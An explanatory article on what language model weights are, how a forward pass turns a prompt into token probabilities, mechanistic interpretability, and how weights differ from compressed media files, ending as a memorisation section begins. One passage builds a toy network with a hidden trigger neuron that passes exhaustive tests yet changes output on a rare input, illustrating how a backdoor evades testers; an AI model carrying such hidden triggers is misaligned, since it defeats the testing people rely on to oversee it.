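# Can the weights of an AI model be read for concepts, and why do they do nothing without a prompt?

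## What are a model's weights, and what happens when it runs?

A large language model is a computer system that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each entry in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The model that a company stores or offers for download consists almost entirely of numbers, called weights or parameters. A model may have anywhere from a few thousand to trillions of them. California law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted through training". A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

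A young field called mechanistic interpretability studies whether anyone can find ideas, such as the idea of a capital city, in those numbers. Answering that question requires distinguishing the numbers that stay in the model's file from those that exist only while a computer runs the model on a particular text.

### The file and the program that reads it

Safetensors is a common format for model files from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* describes the layout. The first eight bytes give the length of a header. The header gives the name, number format and shape of each of the model's matrices (rectangular grids of numbers), and where each matrix's data begin and end. The rest of the file is the numbers, packed without gaps.

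A sample entry in the tutorial chapter *File Formats* has the name "model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight" and the shape 4,096 by 4,096. This matrix contains 16.8 million numbers and takes up about 34 megabytes at two bytes per number. The name indicates that the matrix is the query projection in the attention part of the first layer, but it doesn't indicate what any individual number is for.

The file contains no instructions. Hugging Face designed the format, Safetensors, partly so that people could open a stranger's file without the risk of running code hidden in it, a risk with the older "pickle" format. The instructions for running the model are in a separate program. A small configuration file beside the weights usually describes the architecture, such as the number and width of its layers, and the program uses that description to put each matrix in its place and multiply in the right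 order. In some formats, the description and the vocabulary are in the same file as the weights, but a program still has to read it. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* lists about twenty projects that use the format, including image generators.

Such a program can be short. The teaching notes *DS 6042 · Lab 02* (2026) describe a 200-line program that implements the basic ideas of a GPT model, released in February 2026 by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Its model has 4,192 weights and, after training on 32,033 first names, generates new ones.

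### One prompt, step by step

Most language models today use an architecture called the transformer. A prompt is the text the model starts from, whoever or whatever supplies it, such as "The capital of France is". The model computes a set of probabilities for the next word from that text, and one such run is called a forward pass.

First, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from the model's vocabulary. Here the tokens are "The", "capital", "of", "France" and "is". The tokeniser then replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. It is an ordinary lookup program, so this step doesn't use the model's weights.

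The program first uses the weights in the embedding matrix, which has one row for every vocabulary entry. The university lecture notes *Transformers* give the sizes for GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, which has 50,257 entries and 12,288 numbers per row, or about 618 million weights in the matrix. The program looks up the row for "France", copies it, and adds numbers that encode the token's position in the prompt. Without a token, it would have no row to look up. The row was already in the file, but the copy in working memory is the first activation. Activations are the temporary numbers that a program computes from the weights and a particular input.

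Five tokens give five lists of numbers, or vectors. Each vector passes through the model's layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, and every layer computes something and adds the result to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far, and it has no weights of its own and does no processing.

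A model needs layers to move information from one token's position to another. Elhage and colleagues considered a transformer with no layers, which turns embeddings straight into scores for the next token. At best, it can learn which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". That isn't enough for the present prompt, because the prediction comes from the vector at the last position, which starts out as the embedding of "is". Information about France has to get there from the token before it.

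Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, each with four stored matrices. From the vector x at each position, the program computes a query (q = W_Q x), a key (k = W_K x) and a value (v = W_V x). To update the position of "is", it multiplies the query there by the key at each position up to and including "is", number by number, and adds up the products for each key. This gives five scores, one per position. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that sum to one, and a high share for "France" means that the head draws mostly on "France". The program then averages the five values in those proportions, multiplies the average by the fourth matrix, W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at "is". So W_Q and W_K determine which positions a head reads from, while W_V and W_O determine what it copies and in what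 form it adds it to the stream.

The four matrices are weights and stay the same for every prompt. The queries, keys, values and shares are activations, which the model computes anew for each prompt. Confusingly, researchers commonly call the shares "attention weights", even though they aren't stored in the model's file. *Attention Satisfies* (2023), a study of factual errors in language models, uses the term this way.

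After the attention heads, each layer has a hidden layer of neurons, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). A neuron multiplies each number in the residual stream by a stored weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, scales another set of stored weights, which the program then adds to the residual stream. A hidden layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which for GPT-3 means 49,152 neurons in each of 96 layers. Many neurons do not stand for one recognisable thing. The hidden layer treats every position separately, so only attention carries information from one token to another.

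After the last layer, the program multiplies the vector at "is" by a final stored matrix, the unembedding, to get one score for each vocabulary entry. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a simplified example with four candidate words after "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text with the same weights.

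### Where the answer comes from

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, traced how a model processes this kind of prompt. They worked mainly on GPT-2 small, which has 117 million weights and 12 layers of 12 heads each, and combined 15 wordings with 15 countries to get 225 prompts. After each layer, they converted the vector at the last position into token probabilities, as though the model ended there. The country's name became noticeable at layer 9 (counting from zero), and the capital's name overtook it at layer 10.

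To find out which heads mattered, Lv and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over the prompts for all the countries, which removes what is specific to one country, and measured how far the score of the right answer fell. Two heads stood out, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10, and both draw mostly on the country's name. A hidden layer late in the model then adds a vector that pushes the residual stream towards the name of the capital. They compare the process to calling a function, get_capital(X), with attention supplying the X. They also found an effect in the final layer that lowers the score of the correct answer in favour of common words. They report the same outline in models of up to 7 billion weights, which is small by the standards of 2026.

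Researchers differ on where the model looks up a fact. For the prompt "LeBron James professionally plays", *Attention Satisfies* says the hidden layers retrieve "basketball" at the tokens of the name, and attention then carries it to the end of the sentence. In the account by Lv and colleagues, attention carries the country to the end first, and most of the retrieval happens there. Both may well occur. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports attention heads that pass "Poland" along and also promote "Warsaw". These accounts agree that attention carries information, but they place the retrieval differently, so the phrase "the place where the model keeps the capital of France" is less precise than it sounds.

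### How training sets the weights

No one writes a model's weights by hand. The annotated code in *Micro-GPT art project by Andrej Karpathy* shows that every matrix in Karpathy's small program starts with small random values. A model in that state produces gibberish.

Training then runs the model on text whose continuation is known. At each token, the program computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The lower that probability, the larger the loss. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example, the loss is 0.82 if the next word was "all" and about 2.5 if it was "that", to which the model gave a lower probability. Backpropagation calculates how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. Gradient descent then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Developers repeat this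 over enormous collections of text, mostly from the web.

Developers then train the model in two shorter rounds, first on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which people have marked one as better. Both rounds adjust the same weights, which stay fixed afterward. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt changes only the context and the activations, even when the model picks up a new task from examples in the prompt.

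No one decides during training that a certain weight should relate to France. The loss falls when the model's predictions improve, however the model arrives at them. If a matrix in layer 9 helps produce the names of capital cities, that is because doing so lowered the loss, and the only record of it is the weights themselves.

### Mechanistic interpretability

Someone who wants to know how the model does it therefore has to work backwards from the finished model. Elhage and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to reverse engineer a transformer's computations, much as a programmer might reconstruct human-readable source code from a compiled program. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) sets a very ambitious goal of completely specifying what a network computes, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode.

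Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in a series of articles on image-classifying networks that OpenAI researchers began in March 2020. At the time, researchers mostly explained such networks with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected the output, and Olah wanted a term for something different. The first article set out to explain how neurons work "in terms of their weights". The term has since broadened. In the strict sense that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, mechanistic work has to identify causes inside the network that lead from input to output. In the loose sense, it includes any study of a model's insides, so a headline about "reading" a model may be based on a study of its activations or its weights.

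Olah's 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a model's weights to a compiled program, its architecture to the machine that runs the program, and its activations to the contents of the machine's memory during the run. Researchers can study either the weights or the activations. To study activations, they choose some inputs, run the model, and record or alter the activations that appear, so what they learn is primarily about those inputs. The weights are the same for every input, so a finding about them could in principle apply to all inputs, but a weight means little by itself. In Olah's account, a weight describes how earlier activations affect later ones, and interpreting it requires already understanding both.

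According to Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a May 2026 post from a company that works on interpretability, most research has gone into activations. Lv and colleagues studied both activations and weights. They studied activations by running 225 prompts and averaging head outputs. But they also took the layer 9 head by itself, multiplied the embedding of a country by the head's stored value and output matrices, and converted the result into vocabulary scores. Some capital cities scored near the top without any sentence about capitals as input, which is a small finding about the weights. They had first needed the prompts to find out which of the model's 144 heads to try.

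## Why do weights do nothing without an input?

A trained model is a mathematical function. Researchers write it as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ (the Greek letter theta) stands for all the weights. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes a whole language model in this notation. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, and only x changes.

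A model's weights are like the 3 and the 2 in the formula f(x) = 3x + 2. Those numbers determine which line the formula describes, but the formula has no value until someone picks an x. Almost all of a model's weights are multipliers, like the 3, and need something to multiply. The weights also need a program to load them, so a model file on a disk lacks both an input and a running program.

### A network with six weights

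Take a network with two input numbers, two hidden neurons and one output:

y = W2 · ReLU(W1 · x), with W1 = [[1, −1], [1, 1]] and W2 = [1, 2]

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The first neuron computes x1 − x2, the second computes x1 + x2, and the output is the first neuron's value plus twice the second's.

For the input (3, 1), the sums are 2 and 4. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the output is 2 + 2 × 4 = 10. For the input (1, 3), the sums are −2 and 4. ReLU turns the −2 into 0, and the output is 0 + 2 × 4 = 8.

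In the second calculation the first neuron outputs 0, so its weights have no effect on the answer. If its output weight were changed from 1 to 1,000, the network would still give 8 for (1, 3), but its output for (3, 1) would rise from 10 to 2,008. Which weights matter therefore depends on the input. For positive inputs, the six weights give the formula 3x1 + x2 when x1 is the larger number and 2x1 + 2x2 when it isn't.

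Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe this way for weights to have no effect and one other, in which the input has nothing in the direction that the weights respond to. For example, with the input (2, 2), the first neuron's weights of 1 and −1 give a sum of zero before ReLU is applied. When they split the weights of a small language model into components, a small fraction of the components was enough to account for the model's behaviour on any one input.

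Weights attached to a silent neuron still take computing time. In a standard model, the program needs access to every weight for every token it generates, according to *Breaking the Boundaries of Long-Context LLM Inference* (2025). It still multiplies these weights by the neuron's output of zero and adds the result to the total. Mixture-of-experts models avoid some of this work. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, explain that such a model contains many alternative blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. In these models, the input also determines which weights the program multiplies.

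### No run, a run on zeros, and a run on one token

"Without a prompt" can mean that nobody runs the model, in which case there is no output, not even a zero or a blank. It can also mean that a developer runs the model without giving it any text, but the developer may then be supplying an input without knowing it. According to *text generation*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's software library, the software fills in a missing prompt with a begin-of-sequence token, a special vocabulary entry that marks where a text starts. If the model's settings don't define one, the software stops with an error, which one user made the title of a forum post, *`bos_token_id` has to be defined when no `input_ids` are provided*.

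Running a network on zeros is different from not running it. The six-weight network gives 0 for the input (0, 0) because every product is zero. But many networks also have biases, which are stored numbers that the program adds instead of multiplying. Training sets them along with the other weights. If the first neuron had a bias of 1, the network would give 1 for (0, 0), and that answer would come entirely from stored numbers.

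Krishnamurthy's formula for a language model's final scores includes a bias for each vocabulary entry. If the last vector were all zeros, the scores would equal those biases. If the biases were zero too, softmax would still give each of GPT-3's 50,257 vocabulary entries a probability of about 0.002%. In ordinary use the vector isn't all zeros, because the input arrives as tokens and every token, including the one numbered 0, has its own row in the embedding matrix.

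A language model comes closest to running without a prompt when its only input is the begin-of-sequence token. This token has an embedding row, so the model can compute an output from it, but it doesn't indicate a topic. In training it typically precedes documents of every kind, so the model outputs probabilities for how a document might begin. Each token the program then samples narrows down what the text is about.

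In *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, Bansal and Sanghavi (2025) generated text this way from two models. OLMo-1B, which had only been trained to predict text, produced a passage about how the coronavirus pandemic had changed people's lives. Without being asked a question, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason step by step, began with a remark about a book's imprint and then broke off with "Wait", as such models often do when they check their work.

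The two researchers wanted these texts because further training on a new task often damages a model's other abilities, and they wanted to prevent that without the original training data. They mixed the generated texts into the new training, which penalises the model for drifting from its old probabilities. For OLMo-1B, whose original data is public, this preserved its earlier abilities better than mixing in a portion of that data. The start token is the same every time, so the texts could differ only through the random draws, and their grammar, facts and habits of style had to come from the weights.

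Other experiments suggest that text generated with little or no prompting resembles the training data. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studied SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models whose training data is public. It compared text that the models generated from an empty string, or from a neutral instruction such as "Generate a text", with continuations of 1,210 human-written documents. The continuations were less similar in meaning to passages in the training data. A prompt narrows the topic and takes the model further from its training data.

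The results also differ between models. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 models short openings with no topic, such as "Actually," or a punctuation mark, and collected 256,000 texts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6% of the time. Meta's Llama models tended to write about literature, and the Chinese Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. About 7% of all the texts got stuck repeating a phrase. Kwon and Zou left out the chat template, the standard text that chat software wraps around a user's message. With the template, the models often asked what the user wanted to discuss.

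A prompt must contain at least one token, but that token can have no content and doesn't have to come from a person. Krishnamurthy notes that the user's prompt has "no special status" once generation starts, since it is just the first part of the sequence. A timer could send a model the same token every hour, or another program could send it an error report, and the calculation would be the same as for a typed question.

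AI agents also need an input, even when they seem to act on their own initiative. In one experiment in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), researchers gave each of 20 models an empty computer environment with web access and "complete freedom" to write about anything. Many produced pictures of the Mandelbrot set or versions of the Game of Life, a simple simulation. The models chose these subjects, but the researchers' program sent the opening instruction and allowed at most ten turns.

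### What lasts from one step to the next

Once a model has produced a token, the text so far becomes the next input. Suppose it has just added "Paris" to "The capital of France is". To produce the next token, each attention head needs a query only for "Paris", but keys and values for all six tokens. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that the program has already computed the earlier keys and values, so it can store and reuse them. They remain correct because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a later token never changes the results at an earlier position.

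This store is the key-value cache, or KV cache. The program can discard the old queries, the attention shares and the outputs of the neurons as it goes. For a CodeLlama model with 7 billion weights and a text of 100,000 tokens, *PackKV* (2025) reports a cache of 50 gigabytes, compared with 14 for the weights. If the cache is deleted, the program can rebuild it by running the text through the model again, because everything in it follows from the text and the weights.

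Some recent models, including Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, replace part of the cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that the model updates with each token. Information from many tokens is mixed together in these numbers. Fu and colleagues could still infer private facts from a small part of this state after a conversation had moved on to public topics. When they copied the state from one conversation into another, the scores behind the model's next answer shifted.

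A chatbot can remember a user's name from last week without any change to its weights. ChatGPT's memory feature, for example, stores personal details, and Fu and colleagues describe how services like it add such details to the prompt of each new request. Services may also keep the cache for a prompt and reuse it when another request begins with the same text. These records are stored separately from the model file, so an operator can erase all of them without changing the model.

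### Having an ability and using it

Philosophers use the word "disposition" for a property that a thing can have without showing it. For example, a dry sugar cube is soluble even if it burns before it ever touches water. Putting it in water is the stimulus, and dissolving is the manifestation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), nothing about an object's actual behaviour seems necessary for it to have its dispositions.

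Philosophers found it hard to define solubility using only what people can observe. In the 1930s, Rudolf Carnap proposed a rule: if an object is put in water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The rule works for wet objects but doesn't settle whether a dry cube is soluble, which was the question. Philosophers later defined solubility by what the cube would do if it were in water. This kind of definition has trouble with a glass wrapped in packing material, which wouldn't break if someone struck it, though most people would still call it fragile. Some philosophers disagree and hold that the wrapped glass is disposed to break only when the packing is off. A filter that blocks a chatbot's answers is a bit like the packing, because it keeps the user from seeing the answers but doesn't change the weights.

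A disposition usually has a causal basis, such as sugar's molecular structure. The encyclopedia discusses a definition by Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, in which the basis is a property that, together with the stimulus, is enough to cause the manifestation. If the disposition involves chance, they only have to be enough to produce the right probability of the manifestation. This probabilistic version fits language models well. The prompt is the stimulus, the next token is the manifestation, and the weights, as the program uses them, fix the probabilities.

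Sugar needs only water to dissolve, whereas weights need a program as well as a prompt. The ability to complete the prompt still depends on the weights, as swapping them while keeping the program and prompt the same shows. With random weights, the program continues "The capital of France is" with gibberish, but with trained weights it can produce "Paris". The program contains nothing about France in either case, so the difference must lie in the weights. They need a suitable program to have any effect, just as a spreadsheet application on a disk needs a processor and an operating system, but the application's file has the same contents whether or not it is running.

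Weights do nothing by themselves, but this doesn't show that they contain nothing. All model files are inactive until a program runs them, including files that then behave very differently, so their inactivity can't show what any of them contains.

A model might answer normally unless its prompt contains one unusual phrase. The six-weight network can have a similar trigger if a third neuron is added that computes x1 − 100, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by 1,000 before adding it to the output. This neuron adds nothing when x1 is 100 or less, so a tester could try all 10,000 pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 100 and the altered network would match the original each time. For the input (101, 1), the original gives 304 and the altered one gives 1,304. The extra neuron was in the file throughout the tests, and anyone could have found it by reading the numbers in a network this small, but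 nobody can do that by eye with billions of weights.

Kwon and Zou's results show a milder version of this. The GPT-OSS models wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of their texts, the lowest share of the four model families. Yet Kwon and Zou note that these models don't necessarily do worse than the others on tests of legal knowledge. When asked a legal question, they can use knowledge that almost never appears when the prompt leaves the topic open. *The Unconditioned Distribution of Current Open LLMs*, a 2024 blog post, shows the same problem with the single most likely text after the start token. It treats Llama 3 8B's output, an arithmetic question with its answer, as a clue that the model's training data contained many such questions. But a version of Mistral known to have been trained on instructions, code and mathematics produced an article on building a birdhouse.

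Knowing that a model has an ability also doesn't tell us what form that ability takes in the weights. A sugar cube dissolves in water because of how its molecules hold together, and no part of the cube stands for dissolving. Similarly, a model could be disposed to answer "Paris" even if no identifiable part of its file stands for Paris or for the idea of a capital city.

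## How do weights differ from a stored song, picture or film?

Like a song in an MP3 file, a model's weights do nothing until a program uses them. A music player needs only the file to play the same song every time, but a program that runs a language model also needs a prompt. It usually needs a random seed too, a starting number from which it computes the "random" draws that pick each token.

### How a JPEG and an MP3 work

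*Digital Compression and Coding of Continuous-tone Still images* (CCITT, 1992) defines the JPEG picture format. An encoder cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites the 64 brightness values in each block as amounts of 64 fixed wave patterns, which range from a uniform tone to a fine checkerboard. In principle this step loses nothing, because adding up the patterns in those amounts gives back the block. The encoder treats colour information the same way.

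The loss comes from rounding. The encoder divides each amount by a step size from a table and rounds the result to a whole number. With a step of 10, an amount of 43 becomes 4, which the decoder turns back into 40. With a step of 20, an amount of 7 becomes 0, and that pattern disappears from the block. Encoders usually use larger steps for the finer patterns, where people are less likely to notice errors. The encoder then packs the rounded numbers with Huffman coding, which gives common values shorter codes. To show the picture, a decoder unpacks the numbers, multiplies them by the step sizes and adds up the patterns. At about 2 bits per pixel, compared with 24 in an uncompressed colour picture, people usually can't tell the result from the original.

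Brandenburg's *MP3 and AAC Explained* describes how MP3 encoders do something similar with sound. A bank of filters splits the sound into 576 narrow frequency bands. A model of human hearing estimates how much error the louder sounds in each part of the spectrum would hide. The encoder rounds the values as coarsely as it can while trying to keep the error below that level, then packs them with Huffman coding. The player doesn't need the model of hearing, because it only has to unpack the numbers and recombine the bands. Film formats save further space by storing many frames as changes from neighbouring frames.

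A published standard gives every number in these formats a meaning, such as the amount of one wave pattern in one block, but no standard does this for a model's weights.

### Finding one thing in the file

An MP3 file is a series of frames in time order, each covering about 26 milliseconds of music at a CD's sampling rate. A player can skip to the third minute by jumping ahead in the file. A JPEG also stores its blocks of pixels in order, each in its own stretch of the file. The blocks' codes vary in length, so a decoder may have to read from the beginning to find where a particular block starts.

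A program can also go straight to certain parts of a model file, such as the query matrix of the first layer or the embedding row for "France". But no known entry contains the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and the matrices that help to produce "Paris" also work on prompts about other things. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) summarises a 2025 study of how models encode relations between things, in which Liu and colleagues found that many neurons contribute to one relation, that different relations share neurons, and that switching off the neurons for one relation can impair others.

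When a prompt asks for a song's lyrics, a language model computes probabilities for the next token rather than using the title as an address to look up a file. It does this whatever the title is, so it may produce lyrics for a song that nobody wrote, whereas a search of a music library would find no such file. The model may also answer that it doesn't know the song, but it generates that answer in the same way, one token at a time.

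### Damage to a few bytes

In an uncompressed picture, changing one byte typically changes one colour value of one pixel. Compressed files are more fragile. A wrong bit in a JPEG can make the decoder start reading the next code in the wrong place, and it may then misread everything up to the next restart marker, which encoders can insert to limit such errors. JPEG also stores each block's average brightness as a difference from the block before, so one error can make a run of blocks too dark. The damage still starts at a definite place in the picture.

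Damage to one weight usually makes little difference. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one random bit in the weights of three models, each with 4 to 9 billion weights, while they worked on 13 kinds of task. When the error was present from the start of the prompt, average accuracy fell from 76.3% to 74.9% on a set of science questions and from 42.4% to 38.2% on programming problems.

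Those averages may hide a few severe failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, each of which randomly flipped about 3 in every 10,000 bits of the model's main weight matrices. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, stayed near normal in most trials despite the many errors, but rose above 100 in 26 trials. In some of these failures, flipping a single bit was enough to reproduce the collapse.

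A bit's position within the number helps explain this. Computers store a weight in a form of scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent. In the common 16-bit format, flipping the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.01 changes it to about 655. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of bit position on activations, and errors in this bit did by far the most damage.

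Some weights also matter much more than others. Subramanian and colleagues studied "super weights", individual weights that an earlier study had found to be critical. Setting a few of them to zero in OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, close to the score of about 50,000 it would get by guessing at random from its vocabulary. The same happened in four other models. In five further models, they chose the weights by size instead, and setting those to zero had no measurable effect.

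A JPEG also has critical bytes, such as the table of step sizes, but the JPEG standard specifies which bytes they are and what they do. Researchers have to find super weights by experiment. These weights don't seem to be specific to any one subject. In the smaller OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in activation for all 1,000 passages the researchers tried.

### Whether the file determines the output

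A model's file and a prompt together determine the probabilities for the next token, apart from small rounding differences. To choose a token, the program computes a number between 0 and 1 from the seed and finds where it falls among the probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33, so "all" gets the numbers from 0 to 0.44, "the" gets those from 0.44 to 0.77, and 0.60 gives "the". With the same seed, the program computes the same numbers. Users can also avoid randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the program always takes the most likely token.

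In practice, chatbots can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to the order in which computers add numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) gives 0.1.

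A company's server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change how the program splits up its sums. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, though the server gives the same output if it receives exactly the same requests. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change a model's answers. A model produces the same tokens each time if the weights, program, prompt, seed and order of arithmetic are the same.

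Music players have rounding differences too. Brandenburg explains that the MP3 standard only limits how far a decoder's output may deviate from that of a reference decoder. Two players can therefore produce slightly different sound waves from one file. These differences stay small because a player doesn't use the sound it has just produced to decide what comes next. A language model computes each new token from the text so far, including its own output. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the program picks, and every later token then depends on a different text.

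### Producing things that nobody put in

A JPEG decoder can add blocky edges that weren't in the photograph, but it can't show a different scene. A person can play a song backwards or mix it with another, but whatever is new comes from that person's instructions.

A model can produce texts that weren't in its training data, as Karpathy's small program does with first names. A language model also can't simply be a table of stored replies, because there are too many possible prompts. With GPT-3's vocabulary, there are about 10^47 different prompts of ten tokens, far more than any collection of text could contain, and the model gives next-token probabilities for all of them. Many of these prompts are nonsense, and their probabilities may be useless, but the model also has to handle sensible questions that nobody has asked before.

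### Prediction as compression

People often describe a language model as a lossy compression of its training text. The term comes up in copyright disputes. Wolters Kluwer's blog post *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, for example, uses it to argue that weights are not a hidden library of works. As *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) explains, lossless compression allows exact recovery of the original, while lossy compression allows only an approximation. MP3 is an example of lossy compression. Language models relate to both kinds, in different ways.

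A model can compress a text without loss using arithmetic coding. Suppose the model gives the first token of a text a probability of 1/8 and the second a probability of 1/2. The encoder divides the range from 0 to 1 among the tokens in the vocabulary in proportion to their probabilities, so the first token might get the range from 0.5 to 0.625. The encoder then divides this range in the same way for the second token, which might get the half from 0.5 to 0.5625. Any number in that half identifies both tokens. In binary, these numbers all begin with 0.1000, so the encoder needs to store only the four digits after the point.

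The token with a probability of 1/8 takes three of those bits, and the one with a probability of 1/2 takes one. In general, a token with probability p takes −log2(p) bits, so the better a model predicts a text, the smaller the compressed file. The training loss is the same quantity, apart from the base of the logarithm, so training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text. According to *Know Your Limits* (2025), large language models are by far the most effective compressors of language.

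To recover the text, a decoder runs the same model, divides the range in the same way and looks up where the stored number falls. Ordinary text generation works in almost the same way, except that the number comes from a random draw instead of a compressed file. Here, the compressed text is the media file and the weights are part of the player. The sender and receiver both need the weights, but the text doesn't have to come from the model's training data.

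Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tested this on data unlike the text that models mostly learn from. They used Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, to compress small greyscale pieces of photographs and short recordings of speech. It reduced the images to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%, according to the abstract, or to 48.0% and 21.0%, according to the detailed results. Either way, it beat the standard lossless formats, PNG for images (58.5%) and FLAC for sound (30.3%). They attribute this to the model's ability to pick up patterns from the earlier part of each sample.

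These figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while each test set was one gigabyte. With the weights included, the compressed images came to about 14,000% of their original size. A large model saves space overall only if people use it to compress a very large amount of data. A much smaller model, with 3.2 million weights, was trained on the first tenth of a gigabyte of Wikipedia text. It compressed the full gigabyte to 17.7% of its original size, with the model's own size included.

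The advantage on sound hasn't held up in more realistic tests. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, point out that the earlier work used 8-bit sound, well below CD quality. Llama-2-7B, a model trained on text, did worse than FLAC on 11 of their 12 datasets. Models they trained on sound beat FLAC at 8 bits and at the 16 bits of a CD, but did worse than it on 24-bit music.

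None of this shows that the weights are a compressed version of the training text. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) argues for something closer to that, namely that training keeps only the information in the data that helps the model with its objective, such as predicting what comes next. The paper reports that models come close to a theoretical limit on how little information they could keep while still predicting well. But its evidence concerns the models' representations (the patterns in their activations), so it doesn't show that anyone could unpack the weights into documents.

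Training can reasonably be called "lossy compression" in the sense that it keeps some of the information in the text and discards the rest, but the term is misleading if it suggests a larger version of a JPEG. A JPEG decoder returns every part of the picture, and the step sizes used for rounding limit how far each stored value can be from the original. A language model has no procedure for returning its training documents one after another, and nothing limits the error in any one document. Lossy compression can still produce a copy, as a JPEG does even though it discards most of the picture's original data.

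### A picture stored as weights

A neural network's weights can also be an ordinary media file. In *COIN*, Dupont, Goliński and colleagues (2021) trained a separate small network for each of 24 photographs. Each network takes a pixel's two coordinates and returns its colour as amounts of red, green and blue. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's colours and the photograph's, summed over all pixels. The neurons apply a sine function to their sums, following a 2020 design called SIREN, because networks with standard neurons had trouble reproducing fine detail.

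Dupont and colleagues store the photograph by saving only the weights, and a program shows it by running the network once for each pixel. One of their networks had 10 layers of 28 neurons, and its weights took up about 14 kilobytes, compared with 1.2 megabytes for the uncompressed picture. At that size the quality was similar to JPEG's, and at smaller sizes it was better, although the best compression methods of the time beat both. Encoding was slow because every picture needed its own training. *L0onie* (2022) notes that the method isn't limited to pictures. A network could store a song by taking a time and returning the height of the sound wave, or a film by taking a time along with the pixel's coordinates.

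Such a network resembles a language model in several ways. It does nothing without an input. No single weight contains the top left corner of the photograph, and changing one weight can alter colours all over the picture. The network also returns colours for points between the original pixels, though nobody supplied colours for those points. A set of weights can therefore have all these features and still be a stored picture.

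The network counts as a stored picture because all the inputs needed to recover the photograph are known. They are the coordinates of its 393,216 pixels, each of which has one correct colour. A program can go through them and get the whole picture back without a user choosing a prompt. For a language model, nobody has a list of prompts that would return its training text. The same opening words also continue in different ways in different documents, so the model learns probabilities for many continuations instead of one correct answer. Dupont and colleagues wanted each network to fit one photograph as closely as possible, while developers of language models want good predictions for text the model has never seen.

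This difference comes from the training, not from the weights themselves. If developers trained a language model on the lyrics of a single song until it gave nearly all the probability to the correct next word at every step, it could produce the whole song from a start token alone. Its weights would be a stored copy of the lyrics. A model trained on a large collection of text could also learn to reproduce a song that appears in it many times, but this would be a small part of what the model does.

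## Do weights contain copies of the works they were trained on?

A model memorises a training text when training leaves it able to reproduce that text closely. The term is standard in machine learning and doesn't imply that a model learns a text as a student would. Researchers estimate that the total amount a model can memorise is far smaller than its training text, but they have also tested particular books and found that at least one model can reproduce a whole novel.

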